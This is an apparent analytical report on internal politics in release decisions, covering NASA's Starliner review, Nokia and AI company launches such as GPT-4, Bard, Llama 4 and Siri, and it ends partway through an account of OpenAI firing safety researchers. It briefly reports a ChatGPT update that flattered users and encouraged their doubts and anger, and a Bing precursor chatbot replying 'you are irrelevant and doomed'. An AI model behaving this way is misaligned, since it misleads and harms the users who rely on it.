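NASA's most serious category of accident is a "Type A mishap". A flight qualifies if, for example, it causes at least $2 million in direct costs and damage or the spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Isaacman put the cost of the Starliner flight at about a hundred times the $2 million threshold, but NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap until February 2026.

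The label triggers an independent investigation. Without it, the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. Precourt's panel thought that a prompt declaration would also have made clear who was responsible for deciding how to bring the crew home. NASA had made a similar declaration about Starliner's first test flight in 2019, classing it as a "high visibility close call", a less serious category.

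"Concern for the Starliner program's reputation influenced that decision," Isaacman said, in remarks that ArcaMax published. If he is right, this is a good example of avoiding blame through the choice of a category. The thruster failures were in the news, but officials could leave off the word that would have triggered an outside investigation into who was responsible.

NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal auditor, gave a more mundane explanation in June 2026. Its report, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, attributed delays after the flight to ambiguous reporting rules and noted that the classification took 21 months. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that NASA agreed to clarify the rules.

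Both explanations could be true, because an ambiguous rule lets people choose the answer that suits them. Isaacman's explanation is more damning but also convenient for him. He was criticizing his predecessors for events before he took office, and he had flown to orbit twice with Boeing's rival. A message from 2024 in which an official cited the program's reputation would be better evidence than his account of other people's motives.

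Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and said that it had made "substantial progress on corrective actions" and "driven significant cultural changes across the team". It called crew safety its highest priority and said it remained committed to the goal of having two providers. NASASpaceflight noted that the company didn't address the criticism of its leadership.

Other writers have drawn opposite lessons from the findings. Roberto, who had earlier studied the Columbia accident, sees another case of leaders failing to make candid discussion possible. Zimmerman, in *NASA on Starliner*, thinks that Boeing built a bad spacecraft and that NASA should stop buying from it. He points out that SpaceX was supervised just as loosely and succeeded. That is a fair argument against blaming loose supervision alone, but it doesn't explain why NASA engineers found it so hard to object. NASA has kept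 Boeing on, but no astronauts will fly on Starliner before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

### Fear at Nokia

NASA's investigators examined a few decisions in great detail. Managers at the phone maker Nokia misjudged their product over several years. Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone, but by 2013 it had agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

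In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Timo Vuori and Quy Huy studied Nokia from 2005 to 2010. They based their explanation on interviews with 76 people, including top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

They found that top managers were afraid of competitors and shareholders. These managers pushed middle managers to deliver faster but didn't fully tell them how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers were more afraid of their bosses and of rival groups inside the company. They kept bad news about the software to themselves or made it sound better than it was. One refused to challenge a senior executive's decision because he had a family and small children.

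Each group's fear made the other's mistakes worse. Top managers heard that the software was progressing well and asked for more, and few of them had the technical knowledge to see through an optimistic report. They also neglected long-term work on the operating system because they overestimated what Nokia could do. Middle managers, who didn't know how far behind the company was, had less reason to risk their jobs by speaking up.

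The middle managers' silence at Nokia fits the definition of blame avoidance better than anything in the Challenger record, because people there described their own fears and what they did about them. The case also adds to the experiments on reporting bad news. In those experiments the boss simply waits for a report, whereas Nokia's bosses were withholding information too.

Vuori and Huy's explanation depends largely on what people remembered after Nokia had lost its market, and managers may find it easier to say they were afraid than to say they didn't see it coming. Fear also may not have been decisive, since the phone maker BlackBerry had different managers and lost its market to the same competitors. In *Ringtone* (2018), Yves Doz and Keeley Wilson put more weight on Nokia's strategy and a 2004 reorganization.

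### Five ways to resist a software project

Most internal politics happens in projects that no commission investigates. For *Information politics*, Grover, Sabherwal and colleagues (2014) had executives studying information systems write anonymous accounts of politics in projects they knew from work. Most of these students had more than ten years' experience. Over four years, the researchers received 190 accounts and dropped 49, mostly because they were incomplete or second-hand.

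They sorted the behaviour in the remaining 141 projects into five types:

| Type | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Pretending | Supports the project in public while withholding or distorting the information it needs |
| Toddling | Claims not to understand the project and keeps changing position on it |
| Hostage taking | Ignores the project's purpose, pursues personal wishes and threatens to quit if challenged |
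| Masterminding | Uses past technical achievements to take control and steer resources towards personal ends |
| Stickling | Lacks the skill or confidence to run the project, and uses the company's rules to gain control of it |

Pretending is the tactic most relevant to a release review. In one account, a healthcare company was installing a new stock-control system. The manager of a subsidiary preferred his old one, which let him soften bad news before it reached headquarters. He openly praised the new system, but he set up its storage locations incorrectly and slowed it down by switching on features it didn't need. The company's management concluded that the software was faulty and let him keep the old system.

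In another case, a clerk kept the paper records that developers needed in order to design a health insurance claims system. He didn't want the system but feared losing his job if he said so, so he gave the developers incomplete, confusing or unusual documents. When the developers missed their deadlines, he blamed them and their supplier. The system arrived late and over budget.

In Delgado-Vega and Shaver's model, a rival could benefit by endorsing a project and then withholding help, as long as the board overrated the endorsement. The subsidiary manager did almost exactly that, although he was defending his control of information rather than competing for a job. At an AI company, a team might similarly welcome a new safety test and then supply an outdated model for it.

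The accounts can't be used to estimate how common such politics is, because the researchers defined politics for people and then asked for examples. They also couldn't check the facts. Someone whose project failed may prefer to remember it as sabotage, while the alleged saboteur might say the software really was bad. Grover and colleagues accept that some pretenders sincerely believe a project will harm the company. Two extra coders agreed with the classification 85% of the time, so the types are fairly clear, but this agreement isn't evidence that the accounts are true.

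### What failures leave out

Case studies are good at showing how a distortion works. They have shown that a missing agenda could wear out NASA's engineers, and that a subsidiary could defeat new software by switching on too many of its features, neither of which a formula would have predicted. Case studies are much worse at showing how often a distortion matters, because investigators nearly always start from a failure.

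The people on the Challenger call made the same mistake when they compared only the flights with damaged seals. Some of those launches were in warm weather and some in cold, so the group couldn't agree on a pattern. The Rogers Commission also included the flights without damage, and found that only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had damaged seals, while every launch below that temperature did. Similarly, yelling and silenced engineers in a dozen failed projects prove little unless successful projects have less of both.

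There are a few rough comparisons, though none is a proper match. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last flight under much the same review system, which suggests that the system was dangerous but not that it usually produced bad decisions. SpaceX had the same customer and the same kind of contract as Boeing, but it built a different spacecraft. Starliner's meetings were hostile but ended in the right decision.

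People also judge a decision differently once they know its outcome, or simply know more. Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that in early 2025 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel commended NASA's handling of the Starliner mission. By December the same panel was criticizing the failure to declare a mishap. It had learned more by then, but readers who know only the later criticism might assume the mistake was obvious all along.

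Blame avoidance is the best supported of the three kinds of behaviour. Nokia's middle managers reported doing it themselves, NASA's administrator alleged it, and the pretenders described by Grover and colleagues blamed others when caught. It didn't always lead people to favour launching. McDonald, who was right to want a delay, argued for one by raising the prospect of a board of inquiry.

Sabotage appears clearly only in the software projects. The managers who pushed for launches wanted them to succeed, and nothing in the Challenger or Starliner evidence suggests that anyone wanted a colleague's mission to fail, however badly people treated one another.

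Strategic endorsement is the hardest to find. The pretenders' support was false, but they used it to cover sabotage. Lund may have endorsed a launch he still doubted, though nobody has shown that he did. None of the cases documents an executive who gave a rival real help in order to share the credit or shift the blame. Investigations of failures would tend to miss credit-sharing, because it should happen mostly in projects that succeed, and those are rarely investigated.

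## What documents, testimony and reporting show about AI releases

AI releases rarely get the kind of inquiry that followed the Challenger disaster. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from journalists' unnamed sources and from the companies themselves. OpenAI is an exception because Elon Musk, one of its founders and now the owner of a competitor, sued it in 2024. His lawyers questioned former executives and directors under oath, and thousands of pages of evidence became public in January 2026. The record on OpenAI is therefore much fuller than the record on its competitors, but that doesn't mean its internal politics were worse.

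Even a full record may leave motives unclear. The best evidence of motive is sworn testimony or a document written at the time. Reports from unnamed sources are weaker, and inferences from who stood to gain are weaker still.

### GPT-4 goes to India

OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board before either published a safety framework. Microsoft described the board, whose processes dated from 2021, in a 2023 statement. Models that crossed certain capability thresholds needed the board's review before their first release or a later deployment. The companies used this process for GPT-4, which they launched publicly in March 2023.

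Before that launch, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized by Windows Central. One of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hadn't mentioned it.

Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, confirmed under oath that Altman's failure to disclose the test was one reason the board later fired him. Heath published the exchange in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Most of the wording came from the questions Musk's side asked, and McCauley mostly answered "yes", so her testimony is good evidence that the test troubled the board but adds little about how the test came about.

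Users in India may have seen early signs of the problems that followed. On 23 November 2022 one of them complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new version of its Bing search engine. The complaint may have nothing to do with GPT-4, because Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 using "earlier models".

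OpenAI seems to have been more cautious than Microsoft about adding GPT-4 to Bing. It reportedly warned Microsoft to move slowly because the model might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers, according to Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway in February 2023, and a journalist's disturbing conversation with it soon made headlines.

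Microsoft's motive can only be inferred. It badly wanted to catch up with Google in search, which would explain the hurry. Its staff may also have thought that a small test didn't count as a deployment. Altman could have kept silent to avoid blame, since the directors might have asked why he hadn't stopped Microsoft. But he also left them out of matters where there was no obvious blame to avoid.

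ChatGPT is the best-known example. Helen Toner, another director, testified that she learned of its launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's live coverage of the trial. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, said the whole board had expressed extreme concern. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview and didn't foresee its success, so Altman may not have thought it worth a board discussion.

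That excuse is less convincing for what Altman allegedly told the directors that winter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes him assuring them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. McCauley confirmed under oath that this assurance was another reason for firing him.

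### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had decided a new model could skip the Deployment Safety Board. She testified that this was incorrect, Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive responsible for legal matters, and his account didn't match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board, AI Directory reported.

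If Murati is right, the safety review process worked because one executive asked another what he had said. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, instead told the jury that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board couldn't accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. But the Piedmont Exedra's court report shows that Schizer was assuming Molo's account was true rather than confirming it.

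The incident also appeared in a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote for the independent directors. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the safety board). The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he had little evidence for this claim when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in October 2025. Every screenshot in the section came from Murati. He had never asked Kwon about it, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

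"I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," Sutskever said. He said he hadn't changed his view of what happened, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo, McCauley's testimony about screenshots and Murati's deposition all depend heavily on Murati, so they are not three independent sources.

There is sworn evidence of what Altman said, but his motive is still an inference. He may have misunderstood Kwon, or wanted to keep to a launch date. If he knowingly attributed the decision to the lawyers, he acted like the safety lead who signs "subject to legal review", except that here the lawyers hadn't agreed to anything. A message between Altman and Kwon from that week would be far better evidence than testimony from another witness who heard about it from Murati.

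### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days. The dispute was over control of the company, not a particular release, but its outcome determined who would oversee later releases.

The directors had struggled for months over who should be on the board. According to depositions published by Heath, they considered adding an AI safety expert, and the candidates included Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled, contributed significantly to a deadlock and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. A chief executive could sincerely want a board with more business experience, and would also be more comfortable with one.

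In April 2023 Altman suggested that another director, Adam D'Angelo, should leave because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company sold access to chatbots, including those of OpenAI's competitors. Toner objected that the board had recently agreed to rule out only directors closely involved with companies training competing models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise the company more actively.

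In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to Fortune (2024), she said on a podcast that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her out. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave.

If these accounts are accurate, this was internal politics, because Altman was trying to weaken the people who supervised him. But Toner and McCauley lost their seats when he returned, and they have reasons to describe the firing as justified. Altman's complaints may also have had good grounds. Sutskever, who voted to fire him, thought Toner's article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director.

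Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had to wait until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent the memo in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". At the trial he stood by his claim that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying" and had set executives against each other, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

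A plotter would be secretive and patient, but so would an honest executive who thought the boss would punish a complaint. Either way, the secrecy made the memo harder to check. Sutskever couldn't recall any discussion with the other directors about interviewing the people he named in it, several of whom could have confirmed or corrected it. He now thinks the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

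Toner said earlier complaints had come to nothing because Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident. This makes his conduct hard to judge, since a forgotten briefing or a misremembered conversation with a lawyer is trivial on its own. The directors saw a pattern in these incidents, but people find patterns more easily when they already distrust someone.

### Why they took him back

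Murati briefly replaced Altman. According to Robertson and colleagues, she testified that she supported his return because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and because the board hadn't followed a process people could trust. Sutskever also changed sides, saying he thought the company would be destroyed. Most of the staff had threatened to leave.

Money could have influenced both decisions. Heath found a text exchange suggesting that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares, which a collapse might have made worthless. Sutskever testified under oath that he had not been concerned about losing his equity, but his lawyer wouldn't let him say how much it was worth.

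Murati's complaint was less about safety than headlines about the trial suggested. In testimony quoted by Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she said her issue "is about Sam creating chaos". She said he told people what they wanted to hear and avoided controversial decisions. A chief executive with those habits could mislead colleagues about a safety review without any particular plan for the model.

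OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. In March 2024 the company announced that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It published only a summary of the findings. The summary is hard to reconcile with McCauley's list, in which three of the six incidents concerned safety reviews. The two accounts are compatible if the old directors thought the products were safe enough but no longer believed what Altman told them about the reviews.

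At the trial in May 2026, Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy and confronted him with his former colleagues' testimony. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers then filed a brief objecting to attacks on his honesty that they considered unsubstantiated. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

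The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim over OpenAI's move away from its charitable origins (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Because the suit was about that move, the verdict doesn't establish whether Altman misled Murati about a safety review, but it does mean we can't treat Molo's version of events as proven.

### A party before the tests

OpenAI's next disputed review was of GPT-4o, a model that could talk and interpret images. The company had promised the White House in 2023 to test new models rigorously. By the spring of 2024 it had an early version of its current testing protocol for catastrophic risks.

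OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch in May. Some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet that date, according to three unnamed people in a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The Post reported that the tests took one week.

OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the schedule had been too tight and the company was rethinking its approach. The results, published that August, rated the model "medium" for its ability to persuade people and "low" for the other dangers. The rules at the time allowed the release only of models rated "medium" or lower.

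The critics and the company agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the tests were good enough. A week might be plenty of time to run automated tests but far too short to investigate a strange result. The party invitation is embarrassing, but it doesn't show that the company was unwilling to cancel, since companies book venues in advance and would send the same invitation either way.

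OpenAI had an obvious competitive reason to launch GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The unnamed sources described pressure from leaders to meet a deadline, but not an executive trying to outdo a colleague. OpenAI has since replaced the framework it was using and no longer tracks persuasion as a danger under the new one.

### The update that flattered its users

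On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released another update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The chatbot praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI published a detailed post-mortem on 2 May. Its staff had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

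The update did well in automated evaluations before its launch. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that could confirm their impression. The company launched the update on the strength of the positive results despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was the wrong decision.

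The New York Times reported that November that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had been among those who doubted the new version, and that users were more likely to return to it. Product staff would have had self-interested reasons to welcome that result, but also an honest one, since a company that ignored its users whenever a few specialists felt uneasy would make many bad decisions too.

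This resembles the choice between the benchmark leader and the safer model in Che and colleagues' theory, because only the favourable evidence was easy to show to a superior. But the theory depends on an adviser hiding what he knows, and here the testers spoke up. The decision-makers heard the objection and gave it too little weight.

This case has the clearest documentary evidence of any here about what the review found, but almost none about motive. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and didn't identify who had argued for the launch. That protects individuals from blame, but engineers often write post-mortems this way because staff are more candid about mistakes when they don't expect punishment. OpenAI also promised to test for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good.

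### An edited risk evaluation at Google

ChatGPT's success alarmed Google's leaders, and the company hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard. It opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023.

In March 2023 two Google reviewers submitted a risk evaluation recommending against the release of the chatbot Bard, The New York Times reported the following month. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that the reviewers' director removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard before the launch had also criticized it harshly. One wrote a message, seen by thousands of colleagues, that called Bard worse than useless and asked the company not to launch it.

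The director gave the Times a different explanation. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in their document and added risks they had missed. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had then decided to go ahead with a limited launch. Google said it had released Bard as an experiment because of its internal debates.

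Both sides agree that she changed the document, and neither has denied that the recommendation disappeared. They disagree about whether the recommendation belonged in the document. The edit made little difference if the leaders saw the reviewers' advice elsewhere. Otherwise, they approved a launch without knowing that two of the reviewers had wanted to stop it. Publishing both versions, with a list of who received each, would settle much of the argument.

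Google's release of Bard is the strongest candidate for a release decision shaped by politics, because a director changed the reviewers' assessment before it reached more senior staff. But the evidence about her motive comes from unnamed sources and inference. She may have wanted to please leaders who were desperate to launch, or to enforce a rule about who decides. Google renamed Bard to Gemini in 2024 and has replaced the underlying models many times since.

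### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta's case is more about an exaggerated result than a dangerous model. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. It advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Researchers soon noticed that Meta had entered an unreleased experimental version, tuned for conversation, in LMArena's rankings. Meta had mentioned this in its launch materials, but not prominently. LMArena said Meta had interpreted the site's policy in a way it didn't expect from model providers, and changed the rules. When LMArena ranked the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

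An anonymous post also accused Meta of training the models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI group, publicly denied this and attributed the models' uneven performance to bugs that outside companies were still fixing. The accusation remains unproven.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. He said Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. In June 2025, Meta had put its AI work under a new organization led by Alexandr Wang, whom it recruited by investing $14.3 billion in his company.

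LeCun spoke on the record, which makes his account stronger than an anonymous one. But he wasn't neutral, because he had founded a separate research group at Meta that had lost influence to the people who built Llama 4, and he disliked the reorganization. His account is good evidence that Zuckerberg punished the team for the result, but weaker evidence of why the team had chosen its benchmarks that way. The team may have feared for their jobs. They were also competing with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models had embarrassed Meta that winter, and any company in that position would want a high ranking.

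### Two groups and one Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that would draw on a user's messages and emails and act within other apps. It advertised these features with its new phones, then postponed them in March 2025.

The following month, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported tension at Apple between John Giannandrea's group, which was responsible for AI and Siri, and Craig Federighi's software group, which had built up its own machine-learning team. Former employees said that some people in the software group resented the AI group's higher pay and faster promotions and had a rude nickname for it. Some members of the Siri team also said they had never seen working versions of features that Apple demonstrated in 2024.

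After the delay, Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, moved Siri from Giannandrea to Mike Rockwell, who reported to Federighi. In December 2025 Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire. The following month the company agreed to use Google's Gemini models for future versions of Siri.

Apple explained the delay as an engineering problem. Federighi said in June 2025 that the company had demonstrated real software, but that its first design wasn't reliable enough and it had to rebuild on a second one. This is quite plausible, since it is hard to make a model act reliably across a phone full of private data. Apple's decision to pay for Gemini also suggests that its own models weren't good enough, which better relations between colleagues wouldn't have fixed quickly.

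The two men had similar rank and competed for the same territory, conditions under which models of rivalry predict obstruction. The reported complaints, however, were of resentment and duplicated work, not sabotage. When Apple postponed the features, Bloomberg reported that Federighi and other executives had already voiced concerns that the features didn't work properly. Federighi's group then gained control of Siri. The concerns were correct, but either ambition or conscientiousness could have led him to raise them.

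### Do these cases need politics to explain them?

Competition between companies, honest disagreement and ignorance can each produce a bad release without scheming. For each case, the table lists the best evidence of motive and the strongest explanation that doesn't involve internal politics.

| Case | Best evidence of motive | Explanation without politics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Inferred | Competition in search, or doubt about whether a test needed approval |
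| GPT-4 Turbo | Inferred from a sworn account of a conversation | A misunderstanding of legal advice |
| Altman's removal | Sworn, from people on opposing sides | Sincere distrust explains the firing, but not the fight over board seats |
| GPT-4o | Unnamed sources | Competition with Google |
| Flattering update | None in the company's post-mortem | Honest misjudgement and a missing test |
| Bard | Unnamed sources and inference | Competition, and a dispute over the reviewers' role |
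| Llama 4 | Inferred from a former executive's account | Competition with DeepSeek and others |
| Siri | Unnamed former employees | An unreliable design |

The board crisis is the only case that clearly can't be explained without internal politics, and even that conclusion depends on believing at least part of what the former directors said under oath. Politics may well have made some of the seven product decisions worse, most plausibly at Google and Apple.

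Competition explains more than any other cause, including why Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all rushed releases within about 18 months of each other despite having different managers and internal disputes. It explains the details less well. Competition with OpenAI gave Google's leaders a reason to launch Bard against advice, but they could have done so without removing the advice from the document. Competition also doesn't explain why Altman would tell his own directors that a review had approved three features if it had approved only one.

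Ignorance explains the flattering update fairly well, since nobody had built a test that would have caught it, though the testers' unease gave OpenAI some warning. Honest disagreement is hardest to rule out for the release of GPT-4o. Careful people could disagree about whether a week of testing was enough, and no later disaster has shown that the tests missed a catastrophic danger.

### No strategic endorsement on record

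No executive in these cases is documented as supporting a colleague's release for the sake of their own standing. The unnamed sources described people who wanted to launch GPT-4o and Bard, but not anyone who privately opposed a launch and publicly backed it to impress a superior or outlast a rival.

The closest example of strategic endorsement in the sworn record concerns a board seat. Sutskever testified that he had at least once expressed support for removing Toner from the board and had discussed it with Altman. By then he had been considering removing Altman for about a year, and that plan would need Toner's vote. He may have supported Altman against her to avoid suspicion. But he also said he disapproved of her article, so he may have been telling Altman what he thought.

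## What employees of AI companies report, and what happened to those who objected

Executives and directors gave most of the testimony about OpenAI. The staff who test models and raise objections have given less, but some have talked to researchers and journalists, and several went public in 2026.

### Persuasion instead of authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on making AI products fairer or less harmful. The interviewees worked at technology and consulting firms with at least 6,000 staff. The interviews took place before any AI company had published a safety framework.

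These employees found product teams friendly. Kate (all the names are pseudonyms) said everyone told her they were happy to help. But she and the others usually had no power to require a change before a launch and no budget to pay for one, so they had to persuade people to make it. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would ask who had the most influence on a team and work out who needed to be in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha worried about messaging engineers too often.

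Senior managers had little reason to back ethics staff. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would "advocate for our team getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Some product teams acknowledged a criticism but said they wouldn't act on it, and others treated ethics as somebody else's responsibility. Ethics staff sometimes stopped working with teams that weren't interested, so the teams that most needed a review may have been the least likely to get one.

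Kate learned to avoid the words "fairness" and "ethics". She told teams she was there to help them make a better product, which she found everyone could support. This is good diplomacy, but someone who reads the file later will see a quality improvement and no sign of an ethical objection.

As at NASA, the people who were worried had the burden of proof. James was an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw any that was strong enough. Product teams also tended to ask for advice only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would threaten the launch date.

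Objecting hurt people's careers. Companies judged employees by their contribution to targets such as revenue or monthly users, and an ethical concern could delay the launch that would meet the target. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left after realizing that if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, without protection. Several people thought the risk was greater for women and minorities. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

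A few interviewees worked at companies with a formal process, in which an early assessment could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval. They mostly liked this process. The other interviewees' influence depended on who their friends were. Dave used his influence to get decisions right, but where staff can raise concerns only through personal influence, a serious concern from someone unpopular or new may go nowhere.

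Product managers might give a different account. When engineers asked whether their model needed to score 80% or 85% on a fairness test, ethics staff often had no clear answer, which left managers on a deadline with little to act on. Ali and colleagues interviewed one director, Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticized it for racial bias in its algorithms.

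Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers, and four of those who agreed wouldn't let the researchers record them. It is hard to say which way the sample is biased, because people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, while people with the most to lose may have stayed away.

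### Three bosses in three months

Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganizations made it harder for ethics staff to keep the relationships they depended on. James had three bosses during his three-month internship.

OpenAI has often reorganized its safety staff. According to The Next Web, it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team that October, when its leader resigned. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026, and its leader became "chief futurist".

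A reorganization doesn't necessarily make safety a lower priority. Staff who move into a product or research group may have more say over a launch than they did in a separate team, and some of these teams broke up because their leaders had left. But a tester who used to know which executive would listen to concerns has to find out again, perhaps a month before a release.

### Projects without a champion

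Chappidi and Singh cite research arguing that an AI system needs both an "internal champion" and an "executive sponsor" to succeed. They also surveyed 28 people who build or oversee AI systems. The respondents described 12 systems their organizations had abandoned and five they thought their organizations should have abandoned but didn't.

Organizational dynamics contributed to eight of the 12 abandonments, and ethical concerns contributed to three. Organizational dynamics is a broader category than politics. It includes changing incentives and weak sponsorship, but also covers projects that customers didn't want or that didn't fit the company's strategy.

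Chappidi and Singh also examined 91 abandoned systems in a database of AI incidents, which relies largely on press reports, and found a quite different pattern. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the abandonments, and organizational dynamics to either three or ten (the paper gives both figures). One reason for the difference is that the database mostly covers systems that had already reached the public, while the survey mostly covers systems that hadn't. Chappidi and Singh also warn that outside reports may miss what goes on inside an organization. A journalist can more easily find out that a chatbot insulted someone than that its sponsor lost interest.

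The five systems that went ahead reveal less about motive, because the practitioners listed reasons to stop, mostly technical ones, rather than their managers' reasons for continuing. One had warned a client that a model would invent details when reading leases, but the client wanted a solution that used AI. Most of those surveyed said their organization had no particular process for deciding whether to build a system. The survey drew few answers, none about a model like GPT-4, so it shows only that such cases occur.

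### Dismissals at OpenAI

In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to a summary in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The fact that she objected before she was fired proves little about why she was fired, because people whose job is to find problems with releases will nearly always have objected to something before they leave.

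A second dispute, in the autumn, is better documented. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

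OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said that it had reached this conclusion after "a thorough investigation" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quoted the statement. OpenAI said it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

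When OpenAI fired members of its safety team, it didn't say publicly what any of them had done. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers gave their own accounts on social media and in a four-page letter, which they published on 8 October:

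- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
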